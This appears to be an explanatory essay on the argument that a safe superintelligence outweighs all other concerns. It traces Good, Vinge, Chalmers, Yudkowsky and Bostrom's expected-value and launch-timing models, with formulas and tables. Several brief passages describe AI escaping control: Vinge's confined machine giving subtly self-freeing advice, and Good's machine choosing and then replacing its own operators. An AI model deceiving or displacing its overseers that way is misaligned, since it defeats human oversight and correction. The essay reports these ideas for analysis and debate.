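# The "good singularity" argument: why some hold that a safe superintelligence outweighs every other concern, and what critics reply

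## What a technological singularity is and what people expect of it

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period of extremely rapid change that begins when machines exceed human intelligence. Medical advances that people would otherwise expect to take a century might arrive within a year or two. A good singularity is one that people survive and that leaves the world far better. Some writers and AI developers hold that it would solve nearly every other human problem or make it irrelevant. From this they infer the dominance claim, which is that the chance of a good singularity outweighs all other present concerns combined.

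The change depends on superintelligence, meaning a system much more capable than the best humans in practically every intellectual field. A single system that outdid the leading mathematicians, physicians and military planners at their own work would qualify, but a program that beats every grandmaster would not if it can only play chess. People disagree about how close the systems of late 2026 are to that level. Most of the writers discussed below expect superintelligence to come from an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, so that capability rises very fast. For instance, one system might find a better way to train its successor, which might then find a further improvement in half the time.

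Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline by Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2012), takes an early example of failed alignment from Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette *With Folded Hands*, in which machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would pose one, and so would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of a hundred lives, the same as saving a hundred people for certain.

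### From Good to Chalmers

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is circular because people would rely on the machine to tell them how to control it, so it would have to cooperate before they knew how to make it cooperate.

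Good also tried to estimate the value of such a machine in money. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated the value of John Maynard Keynes to the world at no less than £100,000 million. Good suggested a "megakeynes", a million times as much, for a machine that would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that backers would offer more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, to build it. With these figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would be enough to break even in expected value. But Good added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might instead become redundant. If a loss of the same size is possible, whether the expected value is positive depends on which outcome is likelier, not on the size of the gain.

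Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described more concretely what the machines would do. He expected them to bring major advances every month in medicine and other pressing fields, while human scientists might have a smaller role. He also expected overpopulation once disease was gone, and unemployment once cheap robots could do the work. The machines would have to give political and economic advice to make up for problems their own existence had caused. Good preferred a single machine under United Nations control. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed, the two machines would confer and decide to join together. An editor of the volume cautioned in a bracketed note that some scientific problems might remain unsolved for a very long time, even with a very good artificial intelligence.

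Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called the event a singularity because, he argued, existing models of the future fail there. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that within thirty years people would be able to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four possible routes: computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He did not think governments could prevent it, since any country that banned the work would give others the advantage, but he thought people could still influence the starting conditions.

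Vinge was much less hopeful than Good about control. He thought the machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He expected confinement to fail because a mind that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would have years, as it experienced time, to devise advice that looked helpful but would also set it free. He expected strict built-in rules to fail too, because they would make the machine less able than unrestricted rivals, which competition would favour.

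The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. His version emphasizes accelerating technological change in general, whereas Good's focuses on machines that design machines. The philosopher David Chalmers collected Kurzweil's forecast and several others in *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), the first long treatment of the subject by a leading academic philosopher.

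| Author and year | What the author expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | machines that set off an explosive development in science | 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | an ultraintelligent machine | more probably than not within the twentieth century |
| Vinge, 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence | between 2005 and 2030 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1996 | a singularity | by 2021 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | human-level AI | by 2030 |
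| Chalmers, 2010 | human-level AI | before 2100, with a probability somewhat over one half |

Good's two dates have passed, as has the date given by Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who later marked his article obsolete. Vinge's window and Kurzweil's date run to 2030. Chalmers thought extrapolating from computer hardware was a poor guide because he saw software as the bottleneck. He reported that most neuroscientists found estimates like Kurzweil's, which rest on when people will be able to emulate a whole brain, too optimistic. He also thought that so many reasonable-looking predictions had failed in the history of AI that their failure ought to shift people's beliefs. The missed dates are good evidence that nobody has known how to time the event, but weaker evidence that it cannot occur.

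Chalmers replaced the forecast with the following argument, whose steps an opponent can deny one at a time.

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
2. If there is such AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence, which he put at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

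"Before long" here means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, so the conclusion allows for a much later date than Kurzweil's. Every step also has the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers (2012) kept both the time scale and the proviso in *The singularity: A reply to commentators*, which answered 26 responses to the paper.

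Chalmers supported the first premise partly with an argument from evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He supported the second by noting that programmers can nearly always improve an existing program. Most of the dispute is over the third premise, which restates Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. It requires what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He conceded that this might be false. If a 10% gain in one generation led to only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would level off about a fifth above its starting point instead of exploding.

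The same paper distinguishes three senses of the word. In a loose sense, "singularity" covers any accelerating technological change with unpredictable results. In a very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. In theory, this would happen if computing speed doubled in two years, then in one, then in six months, and so on, because infinitely many doublings would fit within four years, though physics presumably forbids it. Chalmers settled on a moderate sense, an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

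### The premise that hope and dread share

People who hope for a singularity and people who fear one, who are often the same people, agree that a single transition decides what comes after it. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that the explosion might lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings, a demand for alignment decades before the term was in use. His 1965 paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but a few pages later he allows that the machine's value could be negative. In his introduction, Chalmers mentioned a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty in one sentence, and an end to the human race in the next.

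Vinge was the least willing to call the singularity simply good or bad. He took physical extinction seriously but did not think it the most frightening possibility. His best case included immortality and a future in which humans became their own successors. Yet he found that this best case also looked a lot like the worst one, because minds that can merge, copy themselves and grow without limit might keep very little sympathy for the people they had once been. He ended by suggesting that the new era would not fit old ideas of good and evil.

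A single transition could settle a great deal if it were both fast and irreversible, because there would be no second attempt, whether it went well or catastrophically. In 1959, Good guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came close to the critical size, so there would be only a short interval between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He wanted more work on ordinary computers partly to lengthen that interval and give people time to adapt. In a 1970 paper that lukeprog excerpts, Good argued that keeping a hand on the power switch would be inadequate, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

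People who expect AI to remain one important technology among many, with faults that are corrected along the way, disagree with both those who hope for a singularity and those who fear one. So do people who think intelligence can achieve less than either side assumes. Chalmers pointed out that people care about a singularity because they care about particular capacities, such as those to do science, make weapons, bring about world peace and be happy. An explosion in the ability to design machines would increase these capacities only to the extent that they depend on it, and he thought this link was more plausible for science than for happiness.

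### Three claims that are easy to run together

Discussions of the singularity include three different claims: a forecast that it will happen, a judgement that it could be very good or very bad, and the dominance claim, which ranks a safe superintelligence above every other concern. Careful authors separate at least some of these. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, ask how likely an intelligence explosion is and, separately, what its consequences would be.

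Someone can accept the forecast and the stakes without concluding that a safe superintelligence outweighs every other concern. Chalmers argued that even a small chance of a singularity makes it worthwhile to think about what form it might take and whether anyone can push it in a good direction. That is a reason to pay attention to a singularity, but it doesn't establish how much attention to take away from other problems. In 1970, Good called the possible repercussions enormous, whether good or bad, and his practical proposal was that somebody should start an association to consider the matter.

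The dominance claim further assumes that a good singularity would be worth more than everything else at stake combined, and that what people do now can change its probability. Someone who expects a singularity in fifty years but thinks nothing done today will affect it has no reason to put it first. The claim does not need a confident forecast. If the value is large enough, even a modest probability of a good singularity will outweigh the alternatives in expected value, so doubts about the dates in the table above do not by themselves refute the claim.

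Among those who find the dominance claim persuasive, some want to secure a safe transition above all else, even if that means delay. This concern motivated the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose aim Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Others want to hurry because they think waiting also harms people and carries its own dangers. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces, that intelligent machines threaten human existence but that a culture must still rush towards them if it is to withstand plagues, asteroids and other dangers from the universe. Some critics see the whole expectation of a singularity as a secular religion. Others object above all that it lets people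 dismiss harm to those alive now.

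## The case that a safe transition matters more than anything else

### Yudkowsky's turn from haste to alarm

As a teenager, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" in *Sites*, a mailing list post. The essay gave an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. The surviving wording may differ from that of 1996, because a reader commenting on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, could find no copy older than one updated in 2000. *Superintelligence*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), reproduces the opening, which relies on the same series of ever-faster doublings in computing speed that Chalmers described. In *Re: The Dazzle Effect*, Yudkowsky (2001) called this series a metaphor and not a projection, and said it could begin only after AIs that could do research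 as well as humans were running on existing chips.

Yudkowsky (1996) explained the theory of goals behind the interim meaning in *Re: Singularity-worship*, two weeks after the announcement. People pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. For example, someone crosses a room to get a tissue so they can blow their nose and stop an itch. He thought the meaning of life would have to be a goal that justified itself. He could not work out what that goal was, so he settled on finding it through the singularity, which would bring minds far more intelligent than his own.

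In the Washington Post opinion article *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, the writer Geoff Shullenberger (2026) quotes the essay's phrase "temporary definition of Good" and concludes that the young Yudkowsky saw superintelligence as an end in itself, not a tool. The 1996 explanation only partly supports this. Yudkowsky did put the singularity above every other goal, but as a means of finding out what was worth doing.

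The same theory persuaded him that speed was safe. He expected any mind that questioned all its goals to look for the self-justifying one, and to recognise the objective meaning of human lives if they had one. The "Powers", his name for superhuman minds, would therefore be ethical without anyone making them so, and he thought that built-in laws of robotics might backfire badly. At the end of December, in *Re: Goal-based AI*, Yudkowsky (1996) was still defending his advice to "give 'em ethics instead of emotion, and let 'em loose". This reasoning has a gap, because a mind could understand which goal was justified and still pursue the one its builders had given it. He had seen the problem, since he made his conclusion depend on whether an objective meaning could override built-in goals, but he did not yet treat it as a reason to slow down.

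By September 1998, Yudkowsky thought he had got large parts of the essay wrong. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he still expected the Powers to be ethical, but he no longer inferred that they would let people live, because simple efficiency might require taking people apart for their atoms. He favoured going ahead anyway, reasoning that every earlier generation had died and humanity would certainly die out within a billion years, so it might as well die giving birth to something greater. He wrote that his dedication stayed much the same whether the probabilities were 0% or 90%. Someone with that commitment has little use for safety work, because even a large cut in the chance of extinction would not change what he thinks people should do.

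These ideas soon led to a plan of action. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described the technologies and resources needed to reach the singularity and proposed an institution to pursue it. Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. *The Singularitarian Principles*, a statement from the same period, defines a Singularitarian as a friend, advocate, defender and agent of the singularity. It also allows for people who see the singularity only as a means to something greater, or as merely better than the alternatives.

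Safety became a central question in Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design for a benevolent AI. It separates the question of whether a superhuman mind would help or harm the world from the question of how to build one. Yudkowsky and Ruby, in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, place his change of mind between about 2000 and 2003 and list the blog posts in which he later described it, including *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). Goertzel, who knew him in those years, recalls that he seemed more excited than frightened at first and hoped to solve the problem himself before anyone built an unfriendly machine. Goertzel says he then grew more impressed by how hard it was to define "friendly to humans" clearly, and to make a system keep friendly goals while it improved itself beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky is an author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: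 Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (subtitle as given by the book site Margins).

He had stopped believing that a sufficiently intelligent mind would be good to people of its own accord, but he still treated the singularity as the most important thing people could influence. That view had led him to hurry, and now it gave him a reason to be afraid.

### The argument in premises

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the moral calculation that Yudkowsky's early writings lack. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) is mainly about settling space and mentions a singularity only as one way people now alive might benefit from that settlement. Reaching the dominance claim from his calculation requires premises from other authors. The full argument is as follows.

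1. Superintelligence is feasible and may be near.
2. An aligned superintelligence could solve most other problems or make them moot.
3. The outcome of the transition, good or bad, is hard to reverse.
4. The stakes are vast, because the outcome affects nearly everyone who could ever live.
5. What people do now can shift the odds of a good outcome.
6. People should choose the action with the highest expected value.
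7. Therefore, making the transition safe comes before every other concern.

The argument is about AI in particular because its proponents claim that superintelligence is feasible and may be near. Without that claim, much of the moral calculation would still hold, but it would apply to other dangers, such as engineered diseases or nuclear war. If superintelligence is possible but centuries away, the best course may be to get better at handling such dangers in general. Bostrom recommends something close to this in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He thinks people can directly reduce a few small risks today, such as asteroids, but that building the capacity to deal with larger risks later in the century is more important.

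The second premise, that an aligned superintelligence would solve our other problems, is the reason a safe transition matters to all of them. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a weaker claim. It argues that survival should be civilisation's first priority because people who survive keep the chance to solve their other problems, not that those problems would be solved. Bostrom applies the premise to existential risk itself, arguing that a civilisation with superintelligent advice could foresee dangers better and that, once it had settled many planets, no disaster confined to one of them could destroy it. If the premise is false, there is still a reason to prevent a misaligned superintelligence, since it could kill everyone, but people could do that just as well by never building superintelligence at all.

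Safety work has to be done before superintelligence is built because some mistakes would be irreversible. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers change the design. Bostrom argues that this method fails when nobody can learn from the failure. Extinction is the clearest case, but he also includes futures that people survive but can never put right. In one of his examples, machines replace biological minds and become very wealthy and capable, but none of them is conscious, so arguably nobody is left to enjoy the wealth. If such errors turned out to be correctable, superintelligence would still be extremely important, but people could govern it like other dangerous technologies, by fixing problems as accidents revealed them.

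The stakes have to be vast for a safe transition to take priority automatically. If they were merely large, it would compete with other large problems on roughly equal terms. The claim that present action can shift the odds then makes those stakes a reason to act. Even a very small shift is enough, provided that people know its direction, which is harder than it sounds. Bostrom warns that governments or other groups could use speculative dangers as a pretext for aggression or for oppressive security bureaucracies, and that the net result could easily be more existential risk.

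The argument ranks a safe transition above everything else by maximising expected value, which means multiplying the vast stakes by a small change in probability. Almost everyone would still have reasons to prevent a catastrophe without that rule. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who held that people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. Bostrom also mentions the duty to pass on what earlier generations left, and that most people would probably support reducing the risk if they thought it over. These are good reasons to give existential risk a lot of attention, but none of them implies that it outweighs everything else combined. Maximising expected value does imply this, but it also leads to what decision theorists call fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of an enormous value outweighs any certain modest good.

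### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom began his 2003 paper with an argument that seems to favour speed. The energy of stars is going to waste, and an advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives, so each year of delay is a loss. To estimate the loss, he assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, holds about 10¹³ stars.

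He then estimated how many minds those stars could power. With very advanced computers, the energy of one star might support 10⁴² operations a second, and all the stars together 10⁵⁵. The estimates he used put a human brain at about 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer, so the supercluster could run about 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If a lifetime lasts a century, each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second.

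This figure depends on assuming that a simulated brain would have experiences and that its life would count as much as anyone else's. For readers who doubt this, he gave a second estimate with biological people only. If each star could support 10¹⁰ of them on average, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) potential lives, over a thousand times the number of people now alive. He also reported an earlier estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives a century, but thought it unsuitable as a lower bound because it assumed that people could use all the wasted energy.

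| Assumption about future people | People the supercluster could support at once | Potential lives lost per second of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated minds | 10³⁸ | about 10²⁹ |
| Biological humans | 10²³ | more than 10¹³ |

These are losses only on the impersonal view, which counts the good of all possible future people whether or not they will exist. The lost lives are those that would have begun if the settlement of space had started sooner, not deaths during the second of delay. Bostrom thought that one need not be a utilitarian to regard this as a loss. One need only believe that a good life adds the same value however many other good lives there are and whenever it takes place. Even these conditions can be relaxed somewhat.

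A utilitarian who considered only the argument so far would want technology to advance as fast as possible, because settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity could.

### Why safety outweighs speed

The same reasoning supports the opposite policy once it includes the chance that humanity never reaches that future. Bostrom argued that galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically change when they are settled by only years or decades. Reducing existential risk affects the whole of that future, whereas a delay loses only a small part at the start. He concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

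He did not print the derivation, but it is short. Suppose that the usable future lasts *T* years, that each year of it is worth *v*, and that humanity has a probability *p* of surviving to use it. The expected value of the future is *p × v × T*. Now suppose that a safety programme delays the start by *D* years and raises the probability of survival by *r*. The expected value becomes (*p* + *r*) × *v* × (*T* − *D*). The two are equal when

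*D* = *r* × *T* / (*p* + *r*).

If the usable future lasts a billion years and the programme raises the probability of survival from 99% to 100%, the acceptable delay *D* is 0.01 × 1,000,000,000, or 10 million years. If the programme raises the probability from 49% to 50%, the acceptable delay is twice as long, because waiting loses less expected value. A longer future increases the acceptable delay in proportion, so "over 10 million" is a cautious estimate.

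The value of a year, *v*, cancels out, so the number of lives per second doesn't affect the choice between speed and safety, and a reader who rejects simulated minds gets the same answer. The length of the future matters much more. If the future lasted only a thousand years, one percentage point of safety would be worth a delay of about ten years, and the choice would be close. If it lasted a billion years, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about a millionth of a percentage point.

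The formula leaves out the dangers of waiting. Bostrom notes that the *Stern Review*, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, or about 9.5% over a century. If that figure were right, and a safe superintelligence would remove the danger, waiting ten years would add about one percentage point of risk. A ten-year pause would be worthwhile only if it made the transition safer by more than that. The case for patience therefore supports only delays that lower the total risk. Time spent on alignment research or international agreements could do so, but a decade without such work would probably raise it.

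This version of the argument also doesn't support giving up the technology for good. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches the highest level of technology it could, as an existential catastrophe. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. Reducing thrust to save fuel would let it hover for a while, but it would crash when the fuel ran out, so it has to keep enough thrust to reach space. He adds that the shortest path may not be the best one, and that some capabilities may be fatal to a civilisation that acquires them before it has enough insight and coordination. He describes even a delay of several million years as brief.

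Patience is much harder to justify on the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist, or will exist whatever we do. Bostrom argued that if nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. He called this a large disaster, but one of broadly the same size as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would not automatically come first. He also considered the case where there is at least a 1% chance that a singularity or a cure for ageing will let some present people live for a very long time. People alive now would then have an enormous amount to gain, but they would have to survive until then, which is a reason to hurry. Someone who holds this view must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Bostrom returned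 to this trade-off in a 2026 paper.

### A millionth of a percentage point

The 2003 paper compares safety with speed. Ten years later, Bostrom compared safety with everything else people might do for the world. He began with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and civilisation might last another billion years.

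Bostrom estimated the stakes by assuming that the Earth would remain habitable for another billion years and could sustain a billion people throughout. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, is therefore worth 100 million lives in expected value. This is the most conservative estimate in the paper, and it leaves out space settlement and simulated minds.

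His larger estimate, which includes both, is 10⁵² lives. He wrote that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That comes to 10²⁰ lives, but multiplying his inputs gives 10³⁰, so the printed figure is ten billion times too low. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, because the exact inputs matter little when the numbers are this large.

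He wrote that, given these figures, "one might consequently argue" that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has more expected value than definitely providing any ordinary good, such as saving a billion lives. He proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He did not present it as an absolute principle, since there are other moral ends, and he limited it to actions motivated by an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. In a note, he acknowledged that theories of this type have unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small probabilities.

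The calculation assumes that getting through the present danger would secure the future. If the danger stayed high century after century, humanity would be unlikely to last anything like a billion years, and each reduction in this century's risk would be worth far less. Proponents expect a safe superintelligence to lower the later risk, so the premise that it could solve other problems also supports the estimate of how much there is to gain.

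### Where this leaves poverty and climate change

On these figures, the direct benefits of most good works are too small to affect the ranking. If the future contains 10¹⁶ lives, a health programme that saves a million lives in poor countries has the same direct benefit as reducing existential risk by a hundred-millionth of a percentage point. Almost any project of that size could raise or lower the risk by more than this. Bostrom similarly argues that if a billion lives were saved, the indirect effect on existential risk would almost certainly be larger than the direct benefit.

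Someone who accepts this can still support the health programme, but for the unusual reason that it might reduce existential risk. Healthier and richer countries might cooperate better on dangerous technology, or more of their citizens might become researchers who make it safe. Climate change could matter in a similar way if droughts and migration made great powers trust each other less during the transition. The same person would have to oppose the programme if they thought it slightly increased existential risk, for example by speeding up a technological race. Nobody can measure effects this small, and often nobody can tell whether they are positive or negative. A ranking that looks precise in the abstract may therefore give very little guidance about an actual programme.

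Bostrom worried that new research money would go to relatively minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods, at the expense of machine superintelligence and a few other dangers. He also thought it was a diversion to focus on global catastrophes that carry little or no existential risk. Climate change falls into that group to the extent that people expect it to cause great suffering without ending civilisation.

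Proponents answer the charge of callousness by comparing their priorities to ordinary triage. A nurse who makes a patient with a broken wrist wait knows that the wrist hurts, but she has limited staff and sends them where they will make the most difference. Bostrom similarly argued that unrestricted altruism is too scarce to spend on "a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Everyone who gives to charity makes this kind of choice, since money given to one cause can't go to another.

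This is a good answer to the complaint that ranking problems is wrong in itself, but it is less convincing to someone who doubts this particular ranking. The nurse has seen many similar patients and soon finds out whether the treatment worked. For existential risk, estimates of 10–20% over this century were fairly typical when Bostrom wrote, but he said they relied heavily on subjective judgement. Estimates of how much a given project would change the risk are even more speculative.

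Triage also depends on what other people are already doing, because a tenth doctor at one bedside adds less than the first. Part of Bostrom's case was that almost nobody was working on the problem, which he illustrated with a chart comparing the number of academic papers on human extinction with the numbers on dung beetles, *Star Trek* and zinc oxalate. Existential safety is also a global public good, so a country that pays for it captures only a small part of the benefit, and future people who would gladly contribute cannot. Both points suggest that an extra hour or pound would do more good here than elsewhere. How much more depends on how many people have already taken up the work and whether there is still something useful to add.

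## The case for accepting large risks to get there soon

In 2003, Bostrom argued for putting safety before speed, counting the interests of everyone who might ever live. But many people alive today will die waiting for superintelligence, which gives them a reason to hurry that future people lack. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom worked out how much risk would make sense if only the interests of people now alive counted. He concluded that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that long delays are seldom worthwhile. He did not retract the earlier argument, and his conclusion differs because he changed whose interests he counted.

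### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation could kill the patient. Without it, the risk on any one day is small, but it adds up until the disease is fatal. A sensible patient might accept a large risk of dying in surgery, and might also wait for a while if a better surgeon were on the way. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some people who want to stop AI development use. In Russian roulette, even a small risk looks foolish because anyone who refuses to play is safe.

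The disease in this analogy is ordinary mortality, about 170,000 deaths a day. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody does. He assumes that an aligned superintelligence would cure diseases and reverse ageing.

The surgery analogy is imperfect because a patient's death leaves other people alive, while a failed launch of superintelligence could kill everyone. Bostrom leaves this difference out of his calculation because he adopts the person-affecting view, which does not count the loss of future generations. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether digital minds have moral status. In a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that finding the best date all things considered would require weighing other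 important factors. He had planned to add an analysis from the impersonal view, but put it off to later work that he said might never get done.

### Why a 97% risk can raise life expectancy

The paper's simplest model compares only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. If nobody launches it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and stays there. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

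Let *x* be the probability of failure. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97%. At a 97% risk, the average person could expect 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 more years, compared with 40 without launching.

Bostrom also gives a general version of this threshold. Launching is worthwhile if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of dying before superintelligence, and *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. Someone who faces the same risk *m* every year lives another 1/*m* years on average, so *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400 in the example above.

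Suppose instead that superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because it cannot stop ageing. Then *m*₁ is 1/60 and *m*₁/*m*₀ is 40/60, or two thirds, so the highest acceptable risk drops to one third. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the ratio halves to one third and the highest acceptable risk rises to two thirds.

| Remaining years after a successful launch | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
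|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% figure therefore depends on a cure for ageing. Without one, the threshold is much lower, at one third, which is still twice the risk of a round of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver.

These thresholds are for the probability of human extinction. Bostrom adds that the acceptable probability of misalignment could be higher, possibly 100%, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. His reasoning holds only if survivors would have lives worth living. The model includes no outcome worse than death, and several readers objected that superintelligence might leave people in permanent servitude to the machine or whoever controlled it.

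### How long to wait

The choice is usually between building superintelligence now and building it later, when safety research might have lowered the risk. Bostrom models this by assuming that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. If it falls by 10% a year, a risk of 50% becomes 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. Meanwhile, people keep dying at the ordinary rate of 2.5% a year.

Let *p*₀ be the risk of failure today and *r* the continuous rate at which it declines, which is −ln(1 − *g*) for yearly progress *g*. The waiting time that gives people now alive the longest life expectancy is

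*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If this comes out negative, they should launch at once. Rearranging the formula shows that they should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). With progress of 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%, whether the risk started at 20% or 99%. At that point, another year of research would raise the chance of success from about 81% to 83%, a relative gain of 2.3%, while 2.5% of the people who could have benefited would die. With progress of 50% a year, they should wait until the risk falls to about 3%.

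The following waiting times come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly safety progress | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | never launch |
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
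| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Both very fast and very slow progress on safety favour an early launch. Fast progress soon makes the system safe enough that further waiting is not worthwhile, while very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify years of delay. The longest waits are best when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible.

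The calculations so far give a year of life in the thirty-first century the same weight as one next year. Many people care less about the distant future, which economists represent with a discount rate. At a rate of 3% a year, on Bostrom's assumptions, the 1,400 years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years about as much as 18. In the choice between now and never, the highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to about 44%. The 97% figure, the most quoted in the paper, therefore depends on giving full weight to distant centuries, although almost nobody plans for them.

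Improvements in the quality of life have the opposite effect, but only up to a point. Once life after the launch is long and good enough, the years before it hardly affect the total, which depends mainly on the chance of getting there, so making the future a thousand times better changes little. A large gap in quality between life before and after the launch also reverses the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

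Bostrom's last adjustment is for diminishing returns to extra years of life. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even with a small bonus for playing. He models this reluctance with a curve whose parameter, 0.26, he describes as typical in health economics research. On that curve, a life 35 times as long is about 14 times as good. Someone who valued the next few decades much more than later centuries would need a curve that flattens faster, and would accept less risk.

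The effect of each adjustment is easiest to see with safety progress fixed at 10% a year.

| What the model includes | Initial risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Adding life twice as good after launch | launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Adding diminishing returns to life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

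With all of these adjustments in place, the risk of killing everyone at the best moment to launch is still between 18% and 21%.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

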